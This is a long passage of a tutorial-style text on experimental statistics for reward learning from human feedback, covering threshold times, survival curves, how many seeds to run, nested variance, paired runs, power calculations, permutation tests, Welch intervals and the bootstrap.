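Many people find a threshold time, such as "comparisons get the robot running in 500,000 steps", more meaningful than an area under the learning curve. The threshold here is a performance level on that curve, not a noise level like the noise tolerance threshold. Threshold times are easy to get wrong, and the mistakes tend to favour the less reliable feedback type.

The experimenter should set the threshold before the main runs start. It can come from the application (for example, the slowest speed at which the robot is useful) or from a few pilot runs that don't count towards the result.

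The next step is to smooth the learning curve, so that a noisy evaluation is less likely to count as crossing the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.70, a policy's true score stays at 0.62, and each evaluation has a standard error of 0.05. Each evaluation then has about a 5% chance of landing above the threshold, so at least one in 100 almost certainly will. If the experimenter uses the average of the last five evaluations instead, the chance of a false crossing during the run is below 2%.

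Smoothing doesn't help if the policy really reaches the threshold and then gets worse. Cheng and colleagues observed such a drop when robots moved from free exploration to training on a reward learned from noisy comparisons. A crossing should therefore count only if the curve stays above the threshold for a set period, say 100,000 steps. To count crossings up to step 1,000,000, training then has to continue to step 1,100,000.

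Some runs never reach the bar. All one knows about them is that they would have needed more than a million steps, if they would have succeeded at all. Statisticians call such observations censored. Here are invented results for five runs per type, in thousands of steps:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 300 | 400 | 620 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Comparisons | 450 | 480 | 520 | 560 | 640 |

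Counting each of the two failed runs as 1,000, the least it could have needed, gives an average of 664 for ratings and 530 for comparisons. Dropping the failed runs lowers the ratings average to 440, which makes ratings look faster. The median over all five runs is also lower for comparisons, at 520 against 620, and needs no assumption about the failed runs as long as more than half succeed.

Dropping failed runs causes a larger error as noise increases, because noise makes more runs fail. If heavy noise made four of the five runs on ratings fail and the remaining one took 300,000 steps, counting only that run would make it look as if noise had sped up learning.

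The simplest remedy is to report the share of runs that reach the threshold, which is three out of five for ratings and five out of five for comparisons. With only five runs per type, this difference is weak evidence. If two failures fell at random among the ten runs, both would be ratings runs 22% of the time.

A survival curve adds the timing. It shows the share of runs that have not yet reached the bar at each step, so lower is better:

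| Thousands of steps | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Comparisons | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

If training is limited to 400,000 steps, ratings are the better choice, because they succeed by then in two runs out of five. With 600,000 steps or more, comparisons are better. The average number of steps, with failed runs counted at the limit, is the area under the survival curve up to that limit, so it also depends on the limit. With a limit of 600,000 steps, the average is 500,000 for ratings and 522,000 for comparisons.

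If runs stop at different times, for example because a computer crashed, counting is no longer enough. The usual method is the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

At each time $t_i$ when some run reaches the threshold, $d_i$ is the number of runs that reach it and $n_i$ is the number still training that had not reached it before $t_i$. A crashed run counts in $n_i$ until it crashes. This is valid only if the crash was unrelated to how well the run was going, so it doesn't cover runs that the experimenter stopped because they looked hopeless.

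The experimenter should report results at several thresholds, because one threshold can't distinguish a run that just missed it from a run that learned nothing. For example, all five ratings runs might pass 0.5, three might pass 0.7 and two might pass 0.9, while all the comparison runs pass 0.7 and none passes 0.9. Ratings would then sometimes produce an excellent robot, while comparisons would reliably produce a decent one.

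Average scores can hide this kind of split. Cheng and colleagues report an average success rate of 41.2% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 48.0, on the hammering task with 20,000 comparisons and an error rate of 20%. Two runs that always succeed and three that succeed 2% of the time would give these figures, so no run may have had a success rate near 41%. Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs. This reduces the effect of outliers, but with ten runs it can leave out two complete failures.

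### What to put on the horizontal axis

A learning curve can plot performance against answers, human minutes or environment steps. Suppose three feedback types need the following to reach the same bar:

| Feedback type | Answers | Seconds per answer | Human minutes | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 900 | 4 | 60 | 1.0 million |
| Ratings | 600 | 8 | 80 | 0.8 million |
| Demonstrations | 100 | 60 | 100 | 1.2 million |

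Demonstrations need the fewest answers, comparisons need the least human time, and ratings need the fewest steps, so an author could make any of the three look most efficient by choosing the axis.

Measuring the amount of feedback by the number of answers favours feedback types whose answers take a long time to give, because it counts a minute of careful steering the same as a four-second click. The measure suits a comparison of two algorithms that learn from the same feedback type. For comparisons between types, the number of minutes people spend is closer to what a buyer pays for, but it should include preparation and failed attempts.

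The number of environment steps matters most when steps take a lot of time or money. Metz and colleagues report that a million steps take about an hour in simulation, whereas a physical robot that takes 20 steps per second would need 14 hours, plus repairs. With a fixed dataset, people give all the feedback before the first step, so a curve plotted against steps shows only how easily a policy learns from the finished reward model, not how much feedback of that type is needed.

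When people give feedback during training, answers and steps increase together, and the feedback schedule affects the shape of the learning curve. Cheng and colleagues asked for 500 comparisons in batches of 50 on their walking task. A learning curve plotted against the number of answers would have ten jumps, and any improvement after the last batch would appear as a vertical line. Lee and colleagues tried doubling or halving the first batch while keeping the total the same, and found no big gain from either in most environments. Even so, two feedback types being compared should follow the same schedule, measured in human time.

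### Which measures to use

The primary measure should be final return, normalised so that the random policy scores 0 and averaged over the last ten evaluations of each run. On tasks that a robot either completes or doesn't, the success rate can replace it. Unlike the time taken to reach a threshold, final return has a value for every run, including failed ones, and the experimenter can put it directly into the formula for the interaction. Training should last long enough for the curves to level off, and the amount of each type of feedback should be the same at every noise level. If the results will guide a decision about which type to buy, the amounts of the different types should also take the same human time to provide.

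The most useful secondary measure of the policy is the share of runs that pass each of two or three performance thresholds. If learning speed matters, a survival curve can show how long runs take to reach each threshold. Resampling whole runs can give a confidence interval for any of these measures.

The experimenter should report the reward model's accuracy on clean labels both for held-out clips from the feedback dataset and for clips from the trained policy. These two accuracies help to explain a fall in return. If noise lowers both, it has damaged the reward model generally. If accuracy stays high on the dataset but falls sharply on the policy's own clips, the policy has probably found behaviour that the model scores too highly, like the spot in the Mirage reward. If both stay high and the return still falls, the experimenter should next check whether the training algorithm can handle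 the scale and the constant of the predicted rewards. EPIC is worth adding when the robot will later work in a changed environment.

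## Deciding what to repeat and how many seeds to run

Results vary with the seed, so the experimenter has to decide which steps to repeat and how many times. Even many repeats of the wrong step can leave most of the error in place.

### Sources of variation

| Source | What chance decides | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback dataset | Which clips it contains and which answers are wrong | Draw new clips and new errors |
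| Annotator | The person's skill, attention and taste | Recruit someone else |
| Reward-model seed | Starting weights and the order of the data | Refit the model to the same dataset |
| Policy seed | Starting weights and exploration | Train again on the same reward model |
| Environment | Starting positions, layouts, the task itself | Add evaluation episodes, layouts or tasks |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of chance at a time on five tasks, such as image classification, with 200 runs for most sources. Resampling the training data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and so did retuning the training settings. Yet they observe that researchers often consider it enough to repeat training with different starting weights. None of the tasks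 involved a reward model or a robot, so the proportions may differ in reward learning.

For cases where repeating everything takes too much computation, Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying as many sources as possible in each run brings the average closer to the ideal one than varying a single source does. This takes a fifty-first of the computation that the ideal procedure needs.

### Repeating policies or whole pipelines

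Suppose an experiment has D datasets, M reward models fitted to each dataset, and P policies trained on each reward model. Statisticians call this a nested design, because each policy belongs to one reward model and each reward model to one dataset. The variance of the average return is

$$\text{Var}(\bar J) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{DM} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{DMP}$$

where σ_D, σ_M and σ_P are the standard deviations due to the dataset, the reward model and the policy. Take 0.08, 0.05 and 0.10 as their values, in units of normalised return. With 20 policies on one reward model, the variance is 0.0064 + 0.0025 + 0.0100/20 = 0.0094, so the standard error is 0.097. If the experimenter instead runs the full pipeline 20 times, with a new dataset and a new reward model for every policy, the variance is 0.0189/20 and the standard error is 0.031.

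All of these designs train 20 policies:

| Datasets | Reward models per dataset | Policies per reward model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |

With one dataset and one reward model, the spread of the 20 scores does not reflect most of the error. An unlucky dataset lowers all the scores together, so their standard deviation is still only the policy's 0.10. The experimenter divides this by √20 and reports a standard error of 0.022, less than a quarter of the true one. The "95% interval" then contains the true average only about 37% of the time. If two feedback types are equally good and the experimenter tests each this way, a t-test at the 5% level finds a significant difference about 64% of the time. Adding policy seeds makes this worse, because the reported error shrinks towards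 zero while the true error never falls below 0.094.

With a simulated teacher, a new dataset costs almost nothing, so there is little reason not to repeat the full pipeline. Human feedback can cost more than training. If a new dataset and its reward model cost c times as much as one policy, the best number of policies per dataset is

$$P = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_M^2}}$$

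For c = 10, this gives 3.4 policies per dataset. A budget equal to the cost of 130 policies then pays for ten datasets with three policies each, for a standard error of 0.035. Spending the same budget on one policy per dataset gives a standard error of about 0.040.

Human annotators add another variance term, equal to the variance between people divided by the number of people. If differences between people have a standard deviation of 0.06 and five people take part, the standard error cannot fall below 0.027, however many policies the experimenter trains. The experimenter can split the annotators into groups and treat each group's answers as a separate dataset, but each dataset is then smaller, and the result applies to that smaller amount of feedback.

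### Evaluation episodes and environments

A trained policy also scores differently each time it runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured how much this matters by comparing a network with memory and one without on a small grid-world task. Each network was trained with 30 seeds, and every trained policy was then replayed three more times.

Luck in the evaluation accounted for 25% of the variance in the gap between the networks when the score was the final success rate. Each run also got a yes-or-no verdict, which was "yes" if success reached 75% in two evaluations in a row. Evaluation luck accounted for 76% of the variance in that verdict, and replaying the same saved policies changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points would take 11 seeds with the success rate and 93 with the verdict. An experimenter who reports the share of runs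 that reach a threshold therefore needs longer evaluations, or many more runs, than one who reports final return.

More seeds are a poor way to support a claim about new environments. To estimate the gap between the two networks to within 5 points, Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds if the claim covered only his 64 test layouts and 178 if it covered unseen ones. Adding layouts is more efficient. Similarly, a hundred seeds on HalfCheetah can't show whether demonstrations also tolerate noise on a four-legged robot.

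### Pairing the runs

Some of the variation cancels if both feedback types use the same trajectories and the same seeds. The experimenter collects one set of clips, has the teacher rate and compare those same clips, and starts both policies from the same weights. The analysis then uses the difference within each pair. If both types have standard deviation s and their scores correlate at ρ across n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

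$$\text{Var}(\bar J_A - \bar J_B) = \frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

Pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves that number and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulator that learned tax policies with and without a basic income. With 22 shared seeds, the basic income lowered one measure of inequality by 0.039 in one setting. Analysing the runs as pairs gave a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.052, while treating them as independent gave one from −0.018 to 0.097.

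The savings can also be close to zero. The success rates of Reveron-Fonseca's two networks had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the runs were unrelated, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, and his paired differences varied by about that much. The two networks have different numbers of weights, so sharing a seed did not give them the same starting weights. In Sharma's simulator, by contrast, both versions seem to have settled into the same broad tax regime whenever they shared a seed.

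A comparison of feedback types probably falls between these cases. A set of clips with no fast running in it hurts both ratings and comparisons, but two policies that start from the same weights soon diverge when they learn from different reward models. In the nested example, if sharing clips gives the dataset effects a correlation of 0.7 and the other effects remain unrelated, the correlation between final scores is 0.7 × 0.0064/0.0189 = 0.24. Twenty pairs then give about as much precision as 26 unpaired runs per type, without requiring extra runs.

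When the correlation is zero, a paired t-test gives a wider confidence interval than an unpaired one because it has fewer degrees of freedom: four instead of eight with five pairs. Sharma's statement that pairing loses no efficiency in this case is true only of the variance. With five pairs, the correlation has to exceed about 0.31 before pairing narrows the interval. With 20 pairs, it has to exceed only about 0.07. The experimenter should report the correlation, or the standard deviation of the differences beside that of each feedback type, so that readers can see how much pairing helped.

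### How many runs for each feedback type

The number of runs depends on the spread s, the smallest difference d worth detecting, and how often the experimenter is willing to be wrong. With n independent runs per type, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

$$SE = s\sqrt{2/n}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Suppose the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Chance then pushes the observed difference below the bar half the time, so the test misses it half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, which is the usual standard and is called 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the bar. Setting d = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for n gives

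$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

With s = 0.05, the formula gives 16 runs per type for a difference of 0.05, 44 for 0.03 and 99 for 0.02. The rounded values 1.96 and 0.84 give exactly 98 for the last difference, but the unrounded values give slightly more, which rounds up to 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs because d is squared. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the same three numbers of runs for language models whose accuracy varied by about 5 percentage points between runs.

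Verma warns that s has to be the spread between independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions. By the same reasoning, s should cover the full pipeline. In the nested example, the full pipeline's standard deviation is 0.137, so detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 119 full pipelines per feedback type, and detecting 0.10 takes 30. Using the policy's standard deviation alone would give only 63 and 16.

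Reducing s sometimes takes less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format made the spread about three times smaller, which cut the runs needed from 56 to about 7. But a change like this also alters the system under study. Running more evaluation episodes is a safer way to reduce s, although the gain can be small. For a 5-point gap, averaging three evaluations per run would have cut the seeds Reveron-Fonseca needed from 43 to 36.

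### Runs for an interaction

An interaction compares four averages, one for each cell of the design (a combination of feedback type and noise level). With n runs per cell, each average contributes s²/n to the variance of the interaction, so the total is 4s²/n instead of 2s²/n. The number of runs per cell therefore doubles:

$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

With s = 0.05, detecting an interaction of 0.05 takes 32 runs per cell, 0.03 takes 88, and 0.02 takes 197. There are also four cells instead of two, so the totals are 128, 352 and 788 runs, about four times as many as for comparing two types at one noise level.

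A large interaction can still be easier to detect than a small difference. For the invented types A and B from earlier, the interaction between noise 0 and noise 0.5 was 0.24. With full pipelines and a spread of 0.137, detecting it takes about 11 runs per cell, or 44 in all. Detecting type A's lead of 0.06 at noise 0.5 takes 83 runs per type.

Pairing helps here too. The experimenter can produce clean and corrupted feedback of both types from each set of clips and calculate one interaction per set. If any two cells have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the interaction's variance by 1 − ρ, as before.

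### Estimating the spread in a pilot

The formula needs a value for s, which usually comes from a pilot study. A nested pilot can also show which step to repeat. For example, one could draw ten datasets, fit two reward models to each, and train two policies on each reward model. The variance between policies that share a reward model estimates σ_P². The averages for reward models fitted to the same dataset have variance σ_M² + σ_P²/2, and the averages for datasets have variance σ_D² + σ_M²/2 + σ_P²/4. With the standard deviations used above, these three variances would be about 0.0100, 0.0075 and 0.0102, and σ_M² and σ_D² can be found by subtraction.

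A small pilot gives a very rough value of s. Suppose a pilot of one feedback type gives s = 0.05 and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.05, so the formula recommends 16 runs per type. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true spread, and the number of runs it implies, are:

| Pilot runs | True standard deviation | Runs needed per type |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.026 to 0.31 | 5 to 620 |
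| 5 | 0.030 to 0.14 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.034 to 0.091 | 8 to 53 |
| 20 | 0.038 to 0.073 | 10 to 34 |

*How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on these calculations for reinforcement learning by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot. It also recommends more runs in the main study than the calculation gives, because small pilots tend to underestimate the spread. In one of its examples, the true standard deviation is 1 and a pilot of five runs puts it at 0.6, an error that is larger than average but not unusual. The researcher then chooses 7 runs per algorithm when 17 are needed. (These numbers are for a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The two-sided formula gives 20 instead of 17.)

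*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, estimated the spread from six runs and describes the resulting seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude. For one measure the formula gave 94 seeds, which the paper describes as "more than anyone will train". The number of seeds required also changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data, so a value of s from another experiment is a poor substitute for a pilot. Noise in the feedback could also change the spread, which is a reason to include every cell of the design in the pilot. The interaction formula needs the average variance across cells, and pooling five runs from each of four cells estimates it about as precisely as 17 runs of a single cell would estimate that cell's variance.

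The smallest difference that would change the decision about which feedback to buy is a better choice for d than the difference measured in the pilot. In a HalfCheetah example, Colas and colleagues find that two algorithms differ by 1,382 points on average over five runs each, then calculate how many runs it takes to detect a difference of that size. But the standard error of that difference was about 745, so the true difference could easily have been half as large, and detecting it would then take four times as many runs.

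The experimenter also has to fix the number of runs before looking at the difference. Someone who tests after 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs and stops at the first significant result will find a difference between two identical feedback types about 13% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### The lowest p-value a few runs can give

With three runs per feedback type, an exact permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however large the gap in scores. Suppose three policies trained on ratings all score higher than three trained on comparisons. If the feedback type made no difference, every way of dividing the six scores into two groups of three would be equally likely. The test counts these divisions. Two of the 20 separate the scores completely, one in each direction, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

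| Runs per type | Lowest p, unpaired | Lowest p, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

The paired test only swaps labels within each pair, so n pairs allow 2ⁿ arrangements and the lowest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ. With five pairs that is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach 0.05. Reveron-Fonseca used this test with ten seeds and got the lowest possible p-value, 0.002, whenever the same network did better on all ten.

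*PRIOR* (2026) gives a real example with three runs per version. It prepared a model that answers questions about images in two ways, then trained both versions with reinforcement learning. One averaged 69.58% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the other 67.47% with a standard deviation of 1.08. These averages and spreads imply that every run of the first version beat every run of the second, so the exact permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest it can give with six runs. A t-test that allows for unequal spreads gives a p-value between 0.07 and 0.08. Both are above the usual 0.05 threshold.

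Even a low p-value from a few runs can be due to luck. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah and got p = 0.031, although both sets came from the same algorithm with the same settings. They also repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm at random and found that the t-test's false-positive rate could be slightly above the nominal 5%. They therefore advise setting the significance level below 0.05 and correcting it when a study makes several comparisons.

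### Finding the best of several

Ranking many feedback types takes more runs than comparing two. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight reinforcement learning algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm and environment, and checked how often the studies identified the best algorithm. Identifying it reliably could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

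These numbers are so high because the best algorithms performed similarly and none won in every environment. With three well-separated algorithms, far fewer seeds were enough. Comparing two feedback types on one robot is easier than ranking eight algorithms on 14 tasks. But ranking six feedback types over several robots and noise levels is at least as hard as that eight-algorithm ranking, and if the best types perform similarly, the results probably won't show which one is best.

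### What three runs can support

Training a large language model can be so expensive that even three runs are hard to afford. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration with three different seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that the study tested. By its calculation, confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm at 90% power, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. (For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula.) These seed counts are uncertain because, with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points.

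Adding test questions can't make up for having too few training runs. It measures one trained model more precisely, but doesn't show how a model from another run would turn out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained language models on random rewards, notes that its 200 test questions are not 200 independent training runs.

Someone who can do only three runs should at least repeat as much of the pipeline as possible in each. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models in several consecutive stages and reran every stage for each of three seeds. In an experiment with feedback, each of the three runs should also use a new dataset.

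With three runs per type, a t-test has 80% power only if the true difference is about three times the spread between runs. That is 0.15 when s = 0.05 and 0.42 for the full pipelines in the nested example. The formula gives 2.3 times the spread, which is too optimistic for so few runs. A finding of no significant difference would therefore be nearly uninformative, because it could not rule out a moderate difference or a moderate interaction.

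Researchers can still describe what happened, for example "all three policies trained on ratings scored higher than all three trained on comparisons", and publish all six scores. Jordan and colleagues recommend presenting such results as examples of possible outcomes instead of as a ranking. *SD-Search* (2026), a study of language models that use a search engine, is similarly cautious with five seeds per method. One method averaged 0.428 and another 0.404, each with a standard deviation of 0.008, and the better one led on every seed. *SD-Search* calls this gap consistent but does not claim significance. That is more cautious than necessary, because a t-test on these figures gives a p-value below 0.01.

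Three runs per feedback type can support a slightly stronger conclusion with some planning. If the researcher writes down in advance that ratings will do better, and every ratings run then beats every run with the other feedback type, p = 0.05, because only one of the 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three is evidence that strong for the prediction. If the researcher instead repeats the three-against-three comparison on two tasks and gets this result on both, the two-sided p-value is 2/400 = 0.005, the lowest possible with this design. This is evidence that the feedback type matters on at least one of these tasks, not that it matters in general.

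Another option is to compare reward models instead of policies, since reward models often take much less time to train. If their accuracy on clean labels has a standard deviation of 0.03 between datasets, detecting an interaction of 0.02 takes 71 reward models per cell, or 284 in all. At two minutes each, training them takes less than ten hours. This would not measure how the robot behaves, but three policies per type would also be too few to measure that reliably.

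## Computing intervals and testing the difference

Once the runs are finished, the experimenter has to estimate how much of the result is due to chance. Many studies draw a shaded band around each learning curve and check whether the bands overlap. This often gives the wrong answer because the bands can represent several quantities, none of which measures the uncertainty in the difference between two feedback types.

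### Four kinds of band

Suppose five policies trained on ratings get normalised returns of 0.50, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.74, which average 0.62. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.032. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.089, and dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of 0.040.

| Band | Calculation | Range | With more runs, the band |
|---|---|---|---|
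| Standard deviation | 0.62 ± 0.089 | 0.53 to 0.71 | Stays about the same |
| Standard error | 0.62 ± 0.040 | 0.58 to 0.66 | Narrows |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.62 ± 2.78 × 0.040 | 0.51 to 0.73 | Narrows |
| Minimum to maximum | Lowest and highest run | 0.50 to 0.74 | Widens |

The standard error and the confidence interval measure how precisely the five runs estimate the true average, unlike the standard deviation and the range, which measure how much single runs vary. A band of one standard error on either side of the mean is so narrow that, with five runs, it contains the true average only about 63% of the time.

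The multiplier of 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, with a multiplier of 1.96. With five runs, that "95%" interval contains the true average about 88% of the time.

A single paper can report more than one measure of spread. Li and colleagues shade one standard error around their learning curves but print standard deviations in their table of final returns. With five runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error.

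### Why the interval belongs on the difference

Suppose policies trained on comparisons average 0.76, with the same spread as the ratings runs. Their 95% interval is 0.65 to 0.87, which overlaps the ratings interval of 0.51 to 0.73. But the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of √(0.040² + 0.040²) = 0.057 and a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.27, which excludes zero, so the data favour comparisons. Checking whether the separate intervals overlap exaggerates the uncertainty in the difference because it adds their half-widths, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

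Bands of one standard error mislead in the other direction. If comparisons averaged 0.72, the bands would be 0.58 to 0.66 and 0.68 to 0.76. These bands would not overlap, but the interval for the difference, −0.03 to 0.23, would still include zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends calculating an interval for the difference whenever two intervals overlap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which ran nine seeds per method, treats overlapping intervals as a lack of significance. It also reports that its method scored higher at every iteration from the second round of feedback. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because successive points on a learning curve come from the same runs. Intervals for the differences might have made a stronger case.

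### Welch's interval

For two feedback types in one environment, the standard choice is Welch's interval, which doesn't assume that both types have the same spread:

$$\bar J_A - \bar J_B \;\pm\; t^{*}\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs for each type. The multiplier t* comes from a t-distribution with

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_A^4}{n_A^2(n_A-1)} + \dfrac{s_B^4}{n_B^2(n_B-1)}}$$

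degrees of freedom. With five runs per type, ν is 8 if the spreads are equal and close to 4 if one type accounts for nearly all the variation.

These formulas need only the averages, standard deviations and number of runs, so a reader can apply them to a published table. Li and colleagues, who compared random label flips with errors that depend on the robot's behaviour, report all three. The table below gives three results calculated from their values.

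| Comparison | Difference in return | Standard error | ν | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker at 10% errors: random flips (848) minus magnitude-hybrid (728) | 119 | 62 | 8.0 | −24 to 263 |
| HalfCheetah at 40% errors: random flips (309) minus distance-hybrid (0.04) | 308 | 46 | 4.0 | 182 to 435 |
| Walker, 10% to 40% errors: loss under random flips (728) minus loss under magnitude errors (634) | 94 | 126 | 9.3 | −189 to 377 |

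The HalfCheetah difference is clearly real. All the distance-hybrid runs scored close to zero, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five random-flip runs. An ordinary t-test would give an interval of 203 to 414, which is too narrow because it assumes 8 degrees of freedom.

The Walker difference at 10% could plausibly be zero. In the last row, which is an interaction, random flips seem to do 94 points more damage as the error rate rises, but the data are also compatible with 189 points less. Showing which pattern degrades performance faster on Walker would take far more than five runs.

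These intervals treat the runs in different cells as unrelated. A paired analysis might be more precise, but it would need the individual scores.

### What a count of wins is worth

The 83% that Li and colleagues report at an error rate of 10% is the share of comparisons (20 of 24) in which behaviour-dependent errors gave a lower average return than random flips. But all 24 Welch intervals include zero. The interval for the Walker comparison in the table comes closest to excluding it.

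A count also discards the size of each difference. On Quadruped, magnitude errors lowered the return by 7 points and distance-hybrid errors lowered it by 249, but each counts as one win.

The 20 small wins for random flips, out of 24 comparisons at the 10% error rate, are weak evidence because the comparisons are not independent. On each task, all eight comparisons use the same random-flip average. If the kind of error made no difference, that average would be equally likely to take any of the nine places in the ranking, so it would beat all eight others 11% of the time. Across the three tasks, the chance of at least 20 wins would be 4.8%, compared with 0.08% if the comparisons were independent coin tosses. The evidence is weaker still because 10% is the error rate with the most wins. The shares of wins at 20%, 30% and 40% were 46%, 75% and 67%.

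A single average uses the data better. Because returns on all three tasks run from 0 to 1,000, one can average the returns under the eight kinds of behaviour-dependent error on each task, subtract the result from the random-flip average, and then average these differences over tasks. At an error rate of 10%, behaviour-dependent errors lower the return by 66 points more than random flips do, with a 95% interval of −44 to 177.

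### Resampling whole pipelines

Welch's formula works for averages. For medians, thresholds or areas under a curve, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which simulates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing runs.

Suppose each feedback type has 20 pipelines, each with its own dataset, reward model and policy. The experimenter draws 20 pipelines at random from each type, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the difference between the two types for this sample, and do this 10,000 times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these differences is the 95% percentile interval.

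The experimenter should resample the largest unit that was repeated. If three policies share a dataset, the experimenter resamples datasets and keeps all three policies with each one. If the design uses the same clips for both feedback types at both noise levels, each set of clips drawn keeps its scores from all four cells, and the statistic is the interaction.

*When Do Options Help?* (2026), a study of agents that learn multi-step skills, shows how to state the resampling unit. In its small environments, every condition used the same 350 seeds, and the analysis resampled whole seeds 100,000 times. The saved results of one experiment were only averages over blocks of 35 seeds, so its resampling unit was the block, and it had only ten blocks.

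Resampling policies or evaluation episodes while keeping the same reward model leaves out the uncertainty from fitting that model. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) similarly used a fitted model to estimate how well a decision rule would perform, then bootstrapped the data without refitting the model. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time.

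### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap treats the observed runs as the whole population, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few. For the five ratings runs, the 95% percentile interval is 0.55 to 0.69, narrower than the t-distribution's 0.51 to 0.73. Resampling n runs gives a variance that is, on average, (n − 1)/n of its true value, and the percentile method doesn't widen the interval to account for estimating the spread from so few runs.

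When Colas and colleagues randomly split runs of one algorithm into groups of five, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. In their five-run pilot on HalfCheetah, Welch's test gave p = 0.1, while the bootstrap interval excluded zero.

With only three runs, a bootstrap gives little protection against false positives. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compared two ways of training language-model agents with three shared seeds. Its bootstrap correctly resampled seeds first and then test items within each seed. One resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the seed with the lowest difference drawn three times, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves below its lower end. If the test items added no variation, the interval would therefore run from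 the lowest of the three differences to the highest. It would exclude zero whenever all three seeds agreed on the direction, which happens 25% of the time when the methods are equally good. The paper does describe the coverage of its intervals as approximate.

Drawing more resamples doesn't make up for having few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) ran each algorithm three times per Atari game and drew 50,000 resamples. Drawing that many makes the calculation stable, but the result still depends on only three runs per game.

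Averaging over many tasks helps more. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each task and then calculates one overall score. They tested it on 26 Atari games by drawing small sets of runs from a pool of 200 and checking how often the intervals contained the value for the full pool. Overall scores needed five to ten runs per game for coverage near 95%. The average for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games 30 weren't enough. With three runs per game, even the intervals for overall scores were too narrow. This is expected in theory, because with three runs the bootstrap underestimates the variance by a third in every game, and averaging over games doesn't correct that. A "95%" interval for an average over many games would then contain the true value about 89% of the time.

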